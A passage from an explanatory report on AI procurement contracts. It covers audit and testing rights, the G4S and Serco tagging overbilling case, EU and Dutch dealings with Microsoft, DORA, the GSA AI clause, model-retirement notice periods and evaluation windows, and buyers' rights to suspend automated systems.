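A buyer can check an AI vendor by reading a certificate, testing the model from outside, or sending someone to inspect the vendor. A certificate such as the SOC 2 report covers security rather than accuracy, and it can mislead readers even about security. The EDPS warned that a company can do well in a security audit and still fail a data protection audit.

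The hospital can test the tool from outside by sending it recordings with known correct text and counting the mistakes. This takes only ordinary access to the service, provided the terms of use allow such tests. The main limit is sample size. A tool that makes a serious mistake in 1% of transcriptions would still complete 300 in a row without one about 5% of the time, so 300 clean results are decent evidence that the rate is below 1%. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 to the same standard takes about 30,000 clean results.

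Changes that affect only a small group are even harder to detect. If an update doubled the mistakes on drug names from 2% to 4% for doctors with a certain accent, the hospital would need about 1,100 drug names from those doctors for each version to have an 80% chance of confirming the change at the usual statistical threshold. It would usually need fewer if it replayed the same recordings through both versions. Neither method shows what caused the change, what the vendor does with the recordings, or how next month's version will perform.

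Inspectors inside the company can find out things that outside tests can't, such as when the vendor switched versions, whether it sent some requests to a cheaper model, whether it trained on the hospital's dictations, and whether its own staff already knew about the problem with accents. But inside access doesn't replace testing, because even an engineer who has every parameter of a model must run it to learn its error rate. Training records may show that the data contained few speakers with a given accent, but not how many mistakes result.

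The hospital's strongest evidence would probably be its own dated test scores showing a drop, together with the vendor's version log showing an update the night before.

### How often buyers look

The best figures on the use of audit rights come from ordinary outsourcing in Britain. Under open-book accounting, a supplier shows its client the costs and profits of their contract. The National Audit Office's *Open-book accounting and supply-chain assurance* (2015) surveyed 334 central government contracts worth at least £1 million in the year 2013–14 and extrapolated from them.

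| | Share of all contracts | Share of contracts with the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Contract had an open-book clause | 31% | 100% |
| Government received the data that year | 23% | 75% |
| Government received the data and took steps to check it | 19% | 63% |

Buyers checked nothing in more than a third of the contracts that gave them the right. They did better on large contracts, and the contracts for which they received and checked data made up 87% of the spending the clauses covered. The survey relied on the departments' own answers, and "checked" could mean anything from a contract manager reading the figures to a review by specialists, so the real level of scrutiny was probably lower than the table suggests. The audit office had earlier concluded that government "rarely used" its open-book clauses, according to Local Government Lawyer.

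Some departments had left the clause out because the price was fixed or bidders had competed for the work, and some because the supplier refused. Departments that had the clause mostly blamed its limits on a lack of skills and staff. Stradia, a consultancy, rated 20 government teams that used open-book accounting and found only 3 mature. The others complained mostly about a shortage of accountants. The audit office was unsympathetic and thought the main skill was a willingness to look at the data and ask questions.

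The Ministry of Defence did have specialists. It had used a form of open-book accounting since 1968, and in 2014–15 its cost assurance unit supported reductions of £541 million in what suppliers charged. That figure includes the gap between first quotes and final prices, so ordinary bargaining accounts for some of it. The Cabinet Office's *PPN 004* describes a later government trial, which found that outside defence the method was poorly understood and often expensive to run.

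### The tagging contracts

Serco and G4S supplied the electronic tags that courts and prisons in England and Wales use to enforce curfews. The government paid them £722 million between 2005 and 2013. G4S's contracts gave the government about as strong a right to information as a buyer could want. Every six months the company had to report its actual and forecast costs, and it warranted that its statements were true to the best of its knowledge. The government could claim half of any unexpected savings.

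G4S sent twelve of these reports between 2005 and 2012, and all of them overstated its costs. Mr Justice William Davis set out the figures when he approved the company's settlement with prosecutors in *SFO v G4S C&J* (2020). By the last report, G4S claimed to have spent £278.8 million since the start, while its internal accounts showed £208.1 million. Some reports reused estimates from its 2004 bid and ignored the savings the company had made since. Others included spending that never happened. G4S admitted fraud only over the last three reports, and prosecutors accepted that not all of the difference was due to dishonesty.

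The ministry first discovered that both companies were charging for each court order rather than for each person, so it could be billed four times for one person with four orders. They also went on charging after removing the equipment. In one case, a court told G4S that monitoring was no longer necessary, but G4S billed for another 935 days, about £4,700, because it never received written confirmation. The National Audit Office's *The Ministry of Justice's electronic monitoring contracts* (2013) explains that nobody noticed because the ministry had no figures of its own to compare with the companies' figures. The Home Office, which originally ran the contracts, had planned to read the companies' databases remotely but dropped the plan in 2006 because of problems with secure data transfer.

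The overcharging surfaced when the contracts came up for renewal. Bidders had to supply data, and officials noticed that the average length of G4S's orders looked odd. G4S could not explain it to their satisfaction, so the ministry hired the accountants PwC for a forensic audit that cost more than £2 million. Serco accepted closer scrutiny, but G4S refused, and the ministry referred G4S to the Serious Fraud Office. Both companies maintained that they had billed as they read the contract, and G4S said it had explained its method in writing in 2009. Prosecutors did not find enough evidence that the billing was dishonest.

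According to the Serious Fraud Office, G4S paid the ministry £121.3 million in 2014, including £22.1 million for the government's half of the hidden savings, and later paid a penalty of £38.5 million. A Serco subsidiary admitted to a similar scheme to hide profits and paid £19.2 million (Serious Fraud Office, *SFO completes DPA with Serco Geografix Ltd*). Serco's accounts had passed an outside audit. The accounting regulator fined Deloitte £4.2 million over its audits of Serco for 2011 and 2012 (Trendall, 2019, *Serco to pay £23m after Serious Fraud Office probe*).

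The companies repaid the money, but only after eight years and because of a tender they could not avoid. A buyer checking its own records would have caught the overbilling much sooner, since the courts and prisons knew how many people they had tagged. AI buyers face a similar problem, because vendors often charge by the token, a short piece of text, and count the tokens themselves. Some also charge for text that a model generates while reasoning and that the customer never sees. A buyer that logs its own requests can at least check the charges for the text it can see.

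Such records are evidently hard to collect. In 2026 the National Audit Office's *Electronic monitoring system is not working as intended* found that it was still unclear how many people were going unmonitored.

### Microsoft, the Commission and the Dutch state

The EDPS told the EU institutions in 2020 to negotiate detailed and enforceable audit rights and to run regular audits of their own. In May 2021 it opened an investigation into whether the European Commission, the largest of them, had followed its advice on Microsoft. In 2024 it found that the Commission had failed to specify what data Microsoft collected and for what purposes, and to control where the data went (*European Commission’s use of M365 infringes data protection rules*). It ordered the Commission to make changes by December 2024. The Commission and Microsoft challenged the decision in court, according to Digital Watch's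 *EU reviews Microsoft 365 data compliance*.

They also changed the contract, which now specifies the types of data, the purposes and the countries outside Europe that may receive the data, and binds Microsoft's subcontractors to the Commission's instructions. The supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, closed the case in July 2025. In his letter, *Closure of enforcement proceedings in the Commission’s use of Microsoft 365* (2025), he found the Commission "now in control" of its use of the product. He based this on documents from the Commission and Microsoft, and mentioned no inspection of Microsoft's systems. A month earlier, a Microsoft executive had testified under oath in France that he could not guarantee that citizens' data would never reach the US authorities, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft gets EU hall pass despite admitting it can't protect European data*. The amended contract can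 limit that risk, but Microsoft remains subject to American law.

Better terms took five years to arrive. A regulator that could order the Commission to act brought them about, and the audit clause played no visible part.

The Dutch government got further by bargaining as one customer. Since 2014 a central team known as SLM Rijk has negotiated for its ministries with Microsoft, and later with Google, Amazon and European providers, according to Digital Government's *SLM Microsoft, Google Cloud, AWS and EU CSPs*. A privacy assessment commissioned by the team found that Microsoft was collecting diagnostic data from Office for its own purposes. By 2019 the team had limited Microsoft's purposes to providing the service, securing it and keeping it up to date. Privacy Company, the consultancy that did the assessment, reports that the government also won audit rights and committed itself to an independent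 audit every year, with a published summary. The Dutch negotiator, Paul van den Berg, said at a conference that how auditing would work in practice "remains to be seen", according to Privacy Company's *The Hague Forum for Cloud Contracting*.

The team has since used outside reviewers. In 2024 the accounting firm EY examined a Microsoft template for checking cloud systems against the Dutch government's security rules, at the team's request (*Onderzoeksrapport naar BIO Compliance Initiative template Microsoft Azure*, 2024). Microsoft gave the technical fixes to business customers worldwide, but the contract terms covered only central government and its associated bodies, according to *Memo stand van zaken Microsoft*, a government memo on Privacy-Web.

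The AI case is Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that summarises and drafts text inside Office, which SLM Rijk assessed in 2024 (*M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA*, 2024). Microsoft then promised changes in a letter, including an 18-month limit on keeping certain diagnostic data. In the letter, which Microsoft's Belghmidi published, the company said it wanted SLM Rijk to be able to give ministries positive advice. By May 2026 the four high risks had disappeared or shrunk, according to Microsoft's own account, de Ranitz's *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* (2026). The government inspected the product before its ministries depended on it, when a bad report could still lose Microsoft the sale, and few audit clauses give a buyer that much power later.

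Central negotiation does not guarantee that ministries know the terms. *Het Rijk in de cloud* (2025), by the Netherlands Court of Audit, tested three important cloud contracts, including one covering Microsoft 365 for some 57,000 civil servants. The ministries lacked a full overview of what they had agreed. The terms were spread across several documents, often with a reseller or subcontractor in between, and few staff knew them. The court warned against generalising from three contracts. Across government, ministries could produce a risk assessment for only 42 of 126 important cloud contracts. Only two ministries could show that they had consulted SLM Rijk, and only for some contracts, although others used its framework agreements without consulting it. *Dark clouds are looming* (2025), also by the court, reports that the responsible minister accepted the court's main conclusion.

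The Dutch state still asks for audit rights. Its 2026 deal with the European cloud provider StackIT includes compliance audits (DutchNews.nl, 2026).

### What the law requires for banks

EU law prescribes audit terms for banks, so they don't have to bargain for them. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since 17 January 2025 to banks, insurers and most other financial firms in the EU. When a rented technology service supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the firm, an auditor it appoints and its supervisor unrestricted rights to enter, inspect and audit. They may copy relevant documents, and the vendor must cooperate fully. If an inspection would affect other customers' rights, the parties may agree on another form of assurance. The rules cover software and data services in general, so a bank that uses a rented AI model to approve payments will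 probably need these terms.

Hundreds of banks use the same few cloud vendors, and no vendor wants hundreds of separate inspections, so the EU's detailed rules let several customers of one vendor share auditors and split the cost. Banks may also use certificates and the vendor's own audit reports, but for important functions they may not rely on these alone over time. Microsoft's 2018 terms took nearly the opposite approach, requiring customers to start with the vendor's report and explain why they wanted more.

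DORA also lets supervisors inspect the largest vendors directly. The three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities designated 19 critical providers in 2025, according to Finance Magnates' *EU Regulators Advance Third-Party ICT Oversight Under DORA and Reiterate Crypto Warnings*. The lead authority can demand information, investigate and inspect sites, as the consultancy iason summarises. A vendor that refuses faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. The resulting recommendations are not binding, and the vendor may instead explain why it will not follow them. As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to suspend or stop using the service.

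The providers listed in Mitratech's *What the First DORA Incident Report Establishes About Concentration Risk* include Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google Cloud, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. A bank that uses a model through one of those clouds has a supervised host, but the model's developer may fall outside the regime.

It is not yet clear whether the inspections achieve anything. The authorities' June 2026 report counts incidents rather than inspection findings. Financial firms reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025, and nearly a third began with a failure at an outside supplier, according to A&O Shearman's *ESAs 2025 report on major ICT-related incidents*. The authorities published their list of critical providers only in November 2025, so these numbers are best read as a baseline.

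### Testing and information rights for AI

GSA, the US government's central purchasing office, issued a contract clause for AI purchases in autumn 2026, after several drafts. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the government may test a language model from outside, using automated assessments of bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content and other factors of its choosing. The open list favors the buyer, since an agency could, for example, test how a model handles accents without renegotiating.

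The June 2026 draft went into more detail, according to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026). The government did not have to disclose its test questions or methods, and the contractor did not have to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets. Secret questions stop a vendor from tuning its model to pass the test, but they also make a poor result harder to prove, because a contractor can reasonably argue in court that it cannot rebut the results of a test it has never seen. The draft partly dealt with this by requiring the government to give its reasons before ending a contract for cause.

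Outside tests cannot show whether a vendor has kept a promise about data. The draft banned contractors from training models on government data, but an agency would struggle to detect a breach by questioning the model. The draft's provision for audit logs, which track how the system processes data without displaying the data itself, is more useful here. Even so, a contractor could satisfy the draft by collecting written assurances from its own suppliers, so an agency might learn about the model's developer only through the contractor. Tillipman considers the government's failure to secure transparency and audit rights more serious than the public quarrels over how it may use AI.

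The EU's AI Act instead requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build the models into their own systems. The documentation must cover the model's intended tasks, its inputs and outputs, how to integrate it, and the type and origin of its training data, in enough detail for the integrator to understand the model's capabilities and limits. This requirement took effect on 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when it took effect. The Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Developers may protect trade secrets, and the Act exempts many open-source models.

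The developer owes this duty only to the integrator. A hospital that buys a dictation product has no right to the developer's documents unless its own contract grants one. The prescribed list also doesn't include an error rate for the hospital's kind of work.

The Act separately requires providers to inform buyers, but only about systems it classes as high-risk, such as tools for hiring or lending and many medical devices. Providers of these systems must supply instructions that state the accuracy they measured and, where appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups of people. The hospital in Hopkins and colleagues' example needed roughly this information. The sepsis model would probably qualify as high-risk, but the dictation tool probably would not.

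The Act originally set most high-risk duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A buyer that needs accuracy figures sooner should ask for them in the contract.

### The vendors' objections

Vendors say they cannot host an audit for every customer. The EDPS accepted that a company with as many customers as Microsoft would want to avoid this, but replied that one audit can satisfy many of them. Banks do this when they pool their audits. Pooled audits suit customers who want to know the same things, such as whether a data centre is secure. A hospital that wants to know how well a system handles accents may not find other customers to share the cost.

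Inspectors on shared machines could also see other customers' data or learn how to attack the system. This is a good reason to restrict raw access, but not to refuse an audit. Logs without content, such as those in the GSA draft, address much of this risk, as do DORA's alternative forms of assurance.

Trade secrets are the hardest objection to audits, because a developer's weights and training methods are most of what it has to sell. But a buyer rarely needs a copy of either. An independent auditor under a duty of confidentiality can confirm that the vendor ran version 4 on a given date without revealing how it built version 4. The British audit office made a similar distinction about costs, under which the government sees a contract's profits but competitors do not. However, if the vendor may withhold everything about its training data, the auditor can report that a group of speakers gets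 worse results but not whether the vendor could cheaply have prevented it.

Suppliers also fear hold-up by the client, which could use what it learns to squeeze their profits. The National Audit Office listed this among the risks of open-book accounting, along with hostile relations and weaker incentives to innovate. A supplier that must hand back every saving has little reason to look for one. The tagging contracts reduced this problem by letting G4S keep half of any savings, but G4S hid the savings anyway. This objection is weaker for AI audits that examine accuracy or data rather than profit.

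### Which buyers can use these rights

| | Seeing a breach | Proving it | Acting without the vendor's help | Affording it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's certificate | Security controls only | Weak, as the vendor sets the scope | No | Nearly free |
| Buyer's own tests | Worse output, if the tests cover it | Good, if both sides agreed on the test | Mostly | Usually |
| Inspection inside | Version changes, use of data, false reports | Strongest | No | Large or pooled buyers |

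An inspection produces the best evidence but depends most on the vendor's cooperation, as the ministry found when G4S refused closer scrutiny. The ministry could respond by calling in prosecutors, and a European financial supervisor can impose daily penalties. A private buyer normally has to sue for access, which may take longer than the contract has left to run. A clause can reduce that dependence by making refusal itself a breach, which a court could confirm by checking the dates, as with the venture capitalists' deadlines.

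Buyers differ more in whether an audit is worth its cost. PwC's audit cost less than 0.3% of what the government had spent on tagging. A clinic that pays $60,000 a year for a dictation tool could not justify even a small fraction of PwC's fee, because the usual liability cap would limit its damages to a year's fees even if the audit proved its whole case. For that clinic, running a few hundred recordings with known text through the tool every month and keeping the dated results would be more useful than a broad right to inspect a data centre.

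## Notice and testing when the vendor changes the model

Test scores with recorded dates are the best evidence a small buyer can collect, but they go out of date when the vendor changes the model. Suppose a clinic tests its dictation tool on 300 recordings in March, and its safety committee approves the tool based on the result. If the vendor replaces the model in June, the score and the approval no longer apply to the tool the clinic is using. Templates that staff wrote to suit the old model may also stop working.

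Ordinary software can also change overnight if the vendor hosts it, but a new release usually alters a few functions, which the vendor can list. A language model's behaviour comes from training, so a new version can answer any request differently, and the vendor cannot list the differences because it does not know them all. Software on the buyer's own computers also tends to keep running after the vendor stops supporting it, whereas a hosted model stops working on the day the vendor chooses.

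Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou measured such a shift in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). They gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 improved. The share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put extra formatting marks around its code. That drop is weak evidence that GPT-4 had become worse at programming, but the change would have broken a product that ran its answers automatically. The tasks were narrow and the models are old, so these percentages can't predict how much a 2026 update would change a model's behavior.

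### Pinning, notice and evaluation windows

Version pinning means naming one exact version of a model in every request, usually by its date, as in "claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929". Without a pin, the software may use a general name, such as one ending in "latest", and the vendor decides which version that name refers to. Pinning protects against replacement without notice, but only until the vendor retires the pinned version. A hospital that buys a finished product usually cannot pin the version itself and depends on the integrator to do it.

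A deprecation notice is a warning that the vendor will retire a model version on a stated date. An evaluation window is a period when the old and new versions both run, so the buyer can test the same cases on each. Notice alone does not guarantee a window, because a vendor can announce a retirement before the replacement is ready to test.

The replacement may reject requests that the old model accepted. Many developers lower a setting called temperature, which controls how much a model's wording varies, to get more repeatable output. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Claude models from version 4.7 on reject any temperature other than the default. An integrator that relied on the setting has to change its software before it can compare transcripts.

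### What vendors promised in late 2026

| Supplier and type of model | Minimum notice | A recent retirement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, generally available | 6 months | GPT-5: 11 June to 11 December 2026 |
| OpenAI, specialised variants and image models | 3 months | gpt-image-2: 10 November 2026 to 10 February 2027 |
| OpenAI, previews | May be as short as 2 weeks | gpt-5.5-cyber-preview: 5 November 2026 to 1 February 2027 |
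| Anthropic, publicly released | 60 days | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 30 September to 30 November 2026 |

OpenAI allows itself a faster timeline for safety or compliance reasons. It has also given less notice than its row in the table indicates. On 14 October 2026 it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would leave its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls its models, on 14 January 2027. That is three months' notice for what look like generally available models, and OpenAI's page gives no reason. One customer complained on OpenAI's developer forum that the shutdown came "without required notice", and another asked it to keep GPT-4.1 until it had "a genuine behavioral replacement".

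Anthropic used to promise more. An edition of its *Model Deprecations* from about September 2024 offered at least six months' notice, except for the little-used first generation of Claude, and guaranteed that each model would stay until a date at least a year after launch. Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3 got about six months' notice. Claude Sonnet 3.5 got 76 days in 2025, and every retirement announced since December 2025 has come with 60 to 62 days. Anthropic still publishes an earliest retirement date for new models but now labels these dates tentative.

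Both policies are on documentation pages that the vendors can edit. Anthropic's standard contract has no clause on changes to the service, so a customer that planned around six months' notice probably had no claim when Anthropic cut the period to 60 days. OpenAI warrants that its service will match its documentation, so its customers might argue that the warranty covers the notice periods, but copying the six-month period into the order form would be far safer.

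Buyers who reach the same model through a middleman may get different retirement dates. Anthropic says that Amazon's Bedrock platform and the Google-managed version of Claude have their own retirement schedules, and it tells customers on any cloud platform not to rely on its emails for notice. DigitalOcean, a smaller hosting company, gives 14 days' notice under its *Model Support Policy*, but may adjust that to match the model maker's schedule. Microsoft is more generous, according to an early 2026 edition of its *Model retirements*. It keeps a generally available OpenAI model on Azure for at least twelve months and lets existing customers use it for six more, though some models get only a retirement date.

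### When a retirement reached customers

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the ChatGPT app when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that people who relied on the model for advice had lost it without warning. OpenAI brought it back because some paying users said they needed more time to move work such as creative ideation, according to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (OpenAI, 2026). On 29 January 2026, the company announced a second retirement with 15 days' notice. Business, Enterprise and Edu customers kept GPT-4o until 3 April in their Custom GPTs, the assistants they had configured themselves, so they had about nine weeks' notice for those tools.

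The reprieve came from public complaint, and a single clinic would be unlikely to get one. Developers who had built products around GPT-4.5 got no reprieve. VentureBeat's *OpenAI moves forward with GPT-4.5 deprecation in API* reports that OpenAI gave them three months to leave the API in 2025 and described the model as experimental.

Model retirements also affect customers further down the supply chain. Make sells a tool for linking applications into automated workflows, and some of its customers had built steps that call Claude. When Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 in June 2026, Make warned in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that those workflows would fail and told customers to replace the models themselves. Customers of a dictation product could face a similar problem in February 2027, when OpenAI shuts down four of its transcription models, including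 whisper-1. OpenAI gave its own customers the full six months' notice, but a hospital that buys from one of those customers will hear about the shutdown only if that company passes the notice on.

### The GSA clause

GSA's contract clause for language models, in force since 19 October 2026, is the most detailed public attempt to make notice a contractual duty. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, it overrides conflicting click-through terms and requires the contractor to report within seven calendar days a "material change that materially increases" biased output, weakens guardrails or behavioural constraints, or makes the output less accurate or truthful.

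The seven days run from when the contractor identifies the change, so the report comes after the fact, and an agency could spend weeks using a worse model before the seven days begin. The evaluation window is the duty that helps with planning, and *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) confirms that the final text includes one. Before discontinuing or replacing a model, the contractor must use reasonable efforts to give the agency access to the successor alongside the old model, for at least 30 calendar days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The contractor must also make best efforts to provide tools that let the agency run its tests on the system as its staff use it.

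The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), already had the same 30 and 15 days, with nearly the same "reasonable efforts" qualifier. It also required thirty days' notice before a contractor added or materially changed an AI supplier. The June draft went further, according to Letson and colleagues. Contractors would have had to give thirty days' written notice before adding, replacing or materially changing any model, and immediate notice of emergency changes, followed by an account of what could be rolled back. Neither Zava nor Will mentions these two duties in describing the final clause, so a private buyer who wants them should write them into the contract rather than assume GSA's text includes them.

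BSA, a software trade body whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, had objected to the June draft. In *Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration’s Request for Comment* (2026), it argued that a contractor who builds on someone else's model cannot "flow up" duties to the developer, and it asked GSA to revise the notice terms. The objection is fair, because an integrator cannot promise that a model will stay available when another company owns the servers.

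If a third party controls the model's retirement, Zava explains, the final clause requires the contractor only to pass on the news within five business days of hearing it and make best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it is available. For an agency that buys through an integrator, the 30-day window therefore becomes closer to a duty to forward the news.

### Ten weeks of work, four weeks' notice

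Suppose a hospital's dictation product runs on a model whose developer gives 60 days' notice before replacing it. The integrator spends 32 days adapting its product to the new model and only then tells the hospital, which has 28 days left. The hospital needs 70 days to re-approve the tool, including running its recordings through the new model, having doctors check the mistakes, rewriting templates and getting a decision from the safety committee. For six weeks it must either use a model it has not approved or have doctors type their own notes.

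The table shows how long the hospital would have under different terms while the approved version still runs.

| Term in the hospital's contract | Days available | Days short of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-day report of a harmful change | 28 | 42 |
| Evaluation window of 30 days | 30 | 40 |
| Integrator forwards the developer's notice within five business days | About 53 | About 17 |
| Old version runs until 70 days after the hospital can test the new one | 70 | 0 |

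The third row overstates the hospital's time to test, because the hospital would know about the retirement on day 7 but could not test the adapted product until day 32. Only the last term fixes this. It counts time from the day the hospital gets access to the product it will use, and it sets the old version's end date based on that day.

To honour it, the integrator has to keep the old model available for 42 days after the developer's shutdown. OpenAI says that some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity for this through its sales team, but it publishes no price. If the model fits on one server with eight graphics processors at $3 an hour each, the server costs $24 an hour, or about $24,000 for the six weeks. Split among 50 hospitals in the same position, that is less than $500 each. If only one clinic needs the extension and it pays $60,000 a year, the server would take 40% of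 the fee. A large model may need several servers, and the integrator would also have to pay staff to maintain two versions.

Machines are the main cost for the developer as well. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones, and a server running an old model for a few slow customers cannot serve the many who have moved. A vendor will therefore resist an open-ended promise more than a fixed extension at a fixed price. The hospital should agree on that price when it signs. After the notice arrives, it would pay almost any price up to the cost of six weeks without the tool. This is the kind of hold-up the power plant feared from the coal mine.

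Testing replacements early costs less than extending access to the old model. A buyer can track the earliest retirement dates and test candidates before any notice arrives, but the replacement the vendor recommends may be brand new. Anthropic appears to set the earliest retirement date one year after launch. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 that date is 28 September 2027, which would mean it launched on 28 September 2026, two days before Anthropic told customers to move to it from Sonnet 4.5.

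### Seeing, proving and paying

Buyers notice when a model is retired because their requests start to fail, but they need a notice clause to learn of quieter changes. The GSA wording discourages contractors from testing for these, since a contractor that never tests after an update finds no problems to report, while a careful one reports often. A buyer can avoid this by requiring the vendor to run an agreed set of test cases after every update and send the scores, good or bad, so that a missing report is itself a breach.

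Dates of notice and shutdown are just as easy to prove. "Materially" degraded performance is much harder to prove unless the contract defines it with a number, such as a fall of three percentage points on the agreed recordings. The date the contractor identified the change is in its own files, so without an audit right the buyer may never learn that the notice came two months late.

All of these rights depend on the vendor's cooperation when the buyer needs them. If the vendor breaches the contract by turning off the old version on day 28, the hospital has a claim for damages but no approved model. A buyer can avoid this only if it has its own copy or can use another host that still runs the same version.

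The buyer must also pay for the testing. "Without your own suite, an evaluation window is just a countdown," Zava writes. Testing tools can also be withdrawn. OpenAI's evaluation service was due to close on 30 November 2026, the same day that Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 had lasted about 61 weeks from the date in its name, so a hospital that takes ten weeks to approve each model would spend about a sixth of that time deciding whether to use it. The committee could shorten the process by approving a standard instead of a version, such as a minimum score on the agreed recordings and no new kind of serious mistake. A successor that met the standard would need only a brief review, and Anthropic's 60 days' notice might then be enough.

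## The right to suspend, on both sides

Suppose the hospital's test recordings show in June that the new model confuses two drug names. The safety committee needs ten weeks to review the tool, which keeps writing notes during the review. A suspension right lets the hospital stop the tool without ending the contract.

Lawyers use "suspension" for three different acts: the buyer stops using the system, the buyer stops paying or orders the vendor to stop work, or the vendor cuts off the buyer's access. A clause that only lets the buyer "suspend the service" leaves it unclear whether the monthly fee stops too.

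### Stopping use

The vendor controls the model, but the buyer can stop its own staff and software from using it. A hospital administrator can block log-ins or delete the key, a secret code that the hospital's software sends with each request. Software contracts usually require a customer to pay for a product but not to use it, so the hospital can stop on a doctor's suspicion alone, without a special clause or proof of a breach.

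AI is harder to suspend when it is built into a larger product. If an office suite has no separate switch for its writing assistant, a hospital that distrusts the assistant may have to give up its email as well. The contract should therefore let the hospital's own administrators turn off each AI feature separately.

When buyers don't use their right to suspend, the reason is usually the cost of going without the tool. Suppose a clinic with ten doctors pays $60,000 a year for dictation. During a six-week suspension, each doctor spends an extra hour a day typing. If a doctor's time is worth $100 an hour, the typing costs $30,000 over 30 working days, while the fee for those weeks is about $6,900.

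If the fee continues during a suspension, the clinic pays it either way, so the clinic should suspend once it expects the tool's mistakes to cost more than $30,000. If the fee stops, the threshold falls to about $23,100. The fee affects the vendor's behaviour more than the clinic's decision, because a vendor that still gets paid loses little by repairing the tool slowly.

A second dictation tool on standby would remove most of the typing and make suspension almost free, but at $1,000 a month it costs $12,000 a year. On these numbers, it pays for itself only if the clinic expects a six-week suspension in more than two years out of five. Many small buyers could reasonably decide against it, and their right to suspend would then be worth little.

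Buyers who pay per request stop paying as soon as they stop using the system, unless they have promised a minimum spend. Buyers who reserve capacity pay whether or not they use it. On Microsoft's Azure platform, for example, customers can reserve a fixed amount of computing power for OpenAI models on these terms to get steadier response times (tianpan.co, 2026).

### What US agencies may do

The final version of GSA's clause for language models lets the government suspend use of a model "at any time", Will reports. The June 2026 draft allowed suspension only "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed", words GSA had also used in its March draft under the heading of non-compliance. A vendor could have argued that its model had no performance issue, or that it had already fixed the problem. The final wording removes both arguments. Contracting officers may also add the clause to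 existing contracts.

Suppliers fought harder over what follows a termination. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade association of federal suppliers, objected in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) to paying decommissioning costs, the cost of removing a system after the government ends a contract for cause. It wanted a standard cap and a fixed period, such as 30 or 60 days, to fix the fault first. The June draft already required specific written notice, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). GSA eventually capped the costs at 25% of the affected order.

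Suspension probably worries suppliers less because it may not cost them anything. The March draft had no rule on payment during a suspension, so a vendor could presumably have kept charging a fixed annual fee.

The FAR's standard stop-work clause lets an agency's contracting officer order a contractor in writing to halt all or part of its work for up to 90 days, or longer if both sides agree. The officer need not show that the contractor did anything wrong. The contractor must keep its costs down in the meantime, and before the period ends, the officer must either cancel the order or terminate the work.

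A stop-work order does not necessarily save money. If the halt raises the contractor's costs, the contractor can ask for a higher price or a later deadline once work resumes. An agency that halts a team of engineers building a custom system may therefore pay for some of their idle time.

The stop-work clause is also poorly suited to rented AI. Agencies use it mainly in negotiated contracts, but they usually buy AI under the FAR's standard terms for commercial products, which contain no stop-work paragraph. An agency buying under those terms can end the contract for convenience, which is a much bigger step than suspending it. GSA's clause lets the agency stop using the model, but the agency still needs a term that pauses the fee.

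### Public bodies that switched systems off

Governments have suspended automated systems several times, though press coverage tends to follow the people harmed rather than the invoices.

| System | Time in use before suspension | Replacement | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan's automated fraud rulings on unemployment claims | 22 months, 2013 to 2015 | Staff made the rulings again | The state kept the software for other work |
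| The UK Home Office's tool for sorting visa applicants | About five years, 2015 to 2020 | An interim method that ignored nationality | The department's own tool, so no rental fee |
| "Ed", a chatbot for Los Angeles schools | Three months, 2024 | The website stayed up without the chatbot | About $3 million already paid, of up to $6 million |

The systems were easy to switch off in all three cases. Michigan's unemployment agency kept its automated process running until some months after claimants had sued. It later reviewed about 22,000 of the fraud rulings and found 93% of them wrong. The Home Office dropped its tool in August 2020, while campaigners were challenging it in court. Both bodies could have stopped earlier without anyone's permission. Claimants and applicants suffered from the mistakes, so the officials who could have stopped the systems had little reason to do so.

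The Los Angeles school district acted within weeks, but only because its vendor, AllHere, had run out of money and sent most of its staff home. By then the district had paid half of the maximum price, and a right to stop future payments would not have recovered that money.

The largest suspension came in early 2026, when the US government ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company's dispute with the Defense Department over how the military could use it, as Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* recounts. The order did not stem from a fault in the model. The State Department moved its in-house chatbot to an OpenAI model. The Pentagon got six months to phase out Claude, which suggests that a buyer needs much longer to switch once it has built a model into its systems.

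### Europe's duty to suspend

The EU's AI Act tries to deal with officials' reluctance to suspend AI systems by making suspension compulsory. Under Article 26, a deployer must suspend a high-risk system if it has reason to think using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also inform the provider or distributor, and the national authority, without undue delay. The threshold is low, so a public body that heard credible complaints of wrongful fraud rulings would probably have to stop using the system before anyone had proved the cause.

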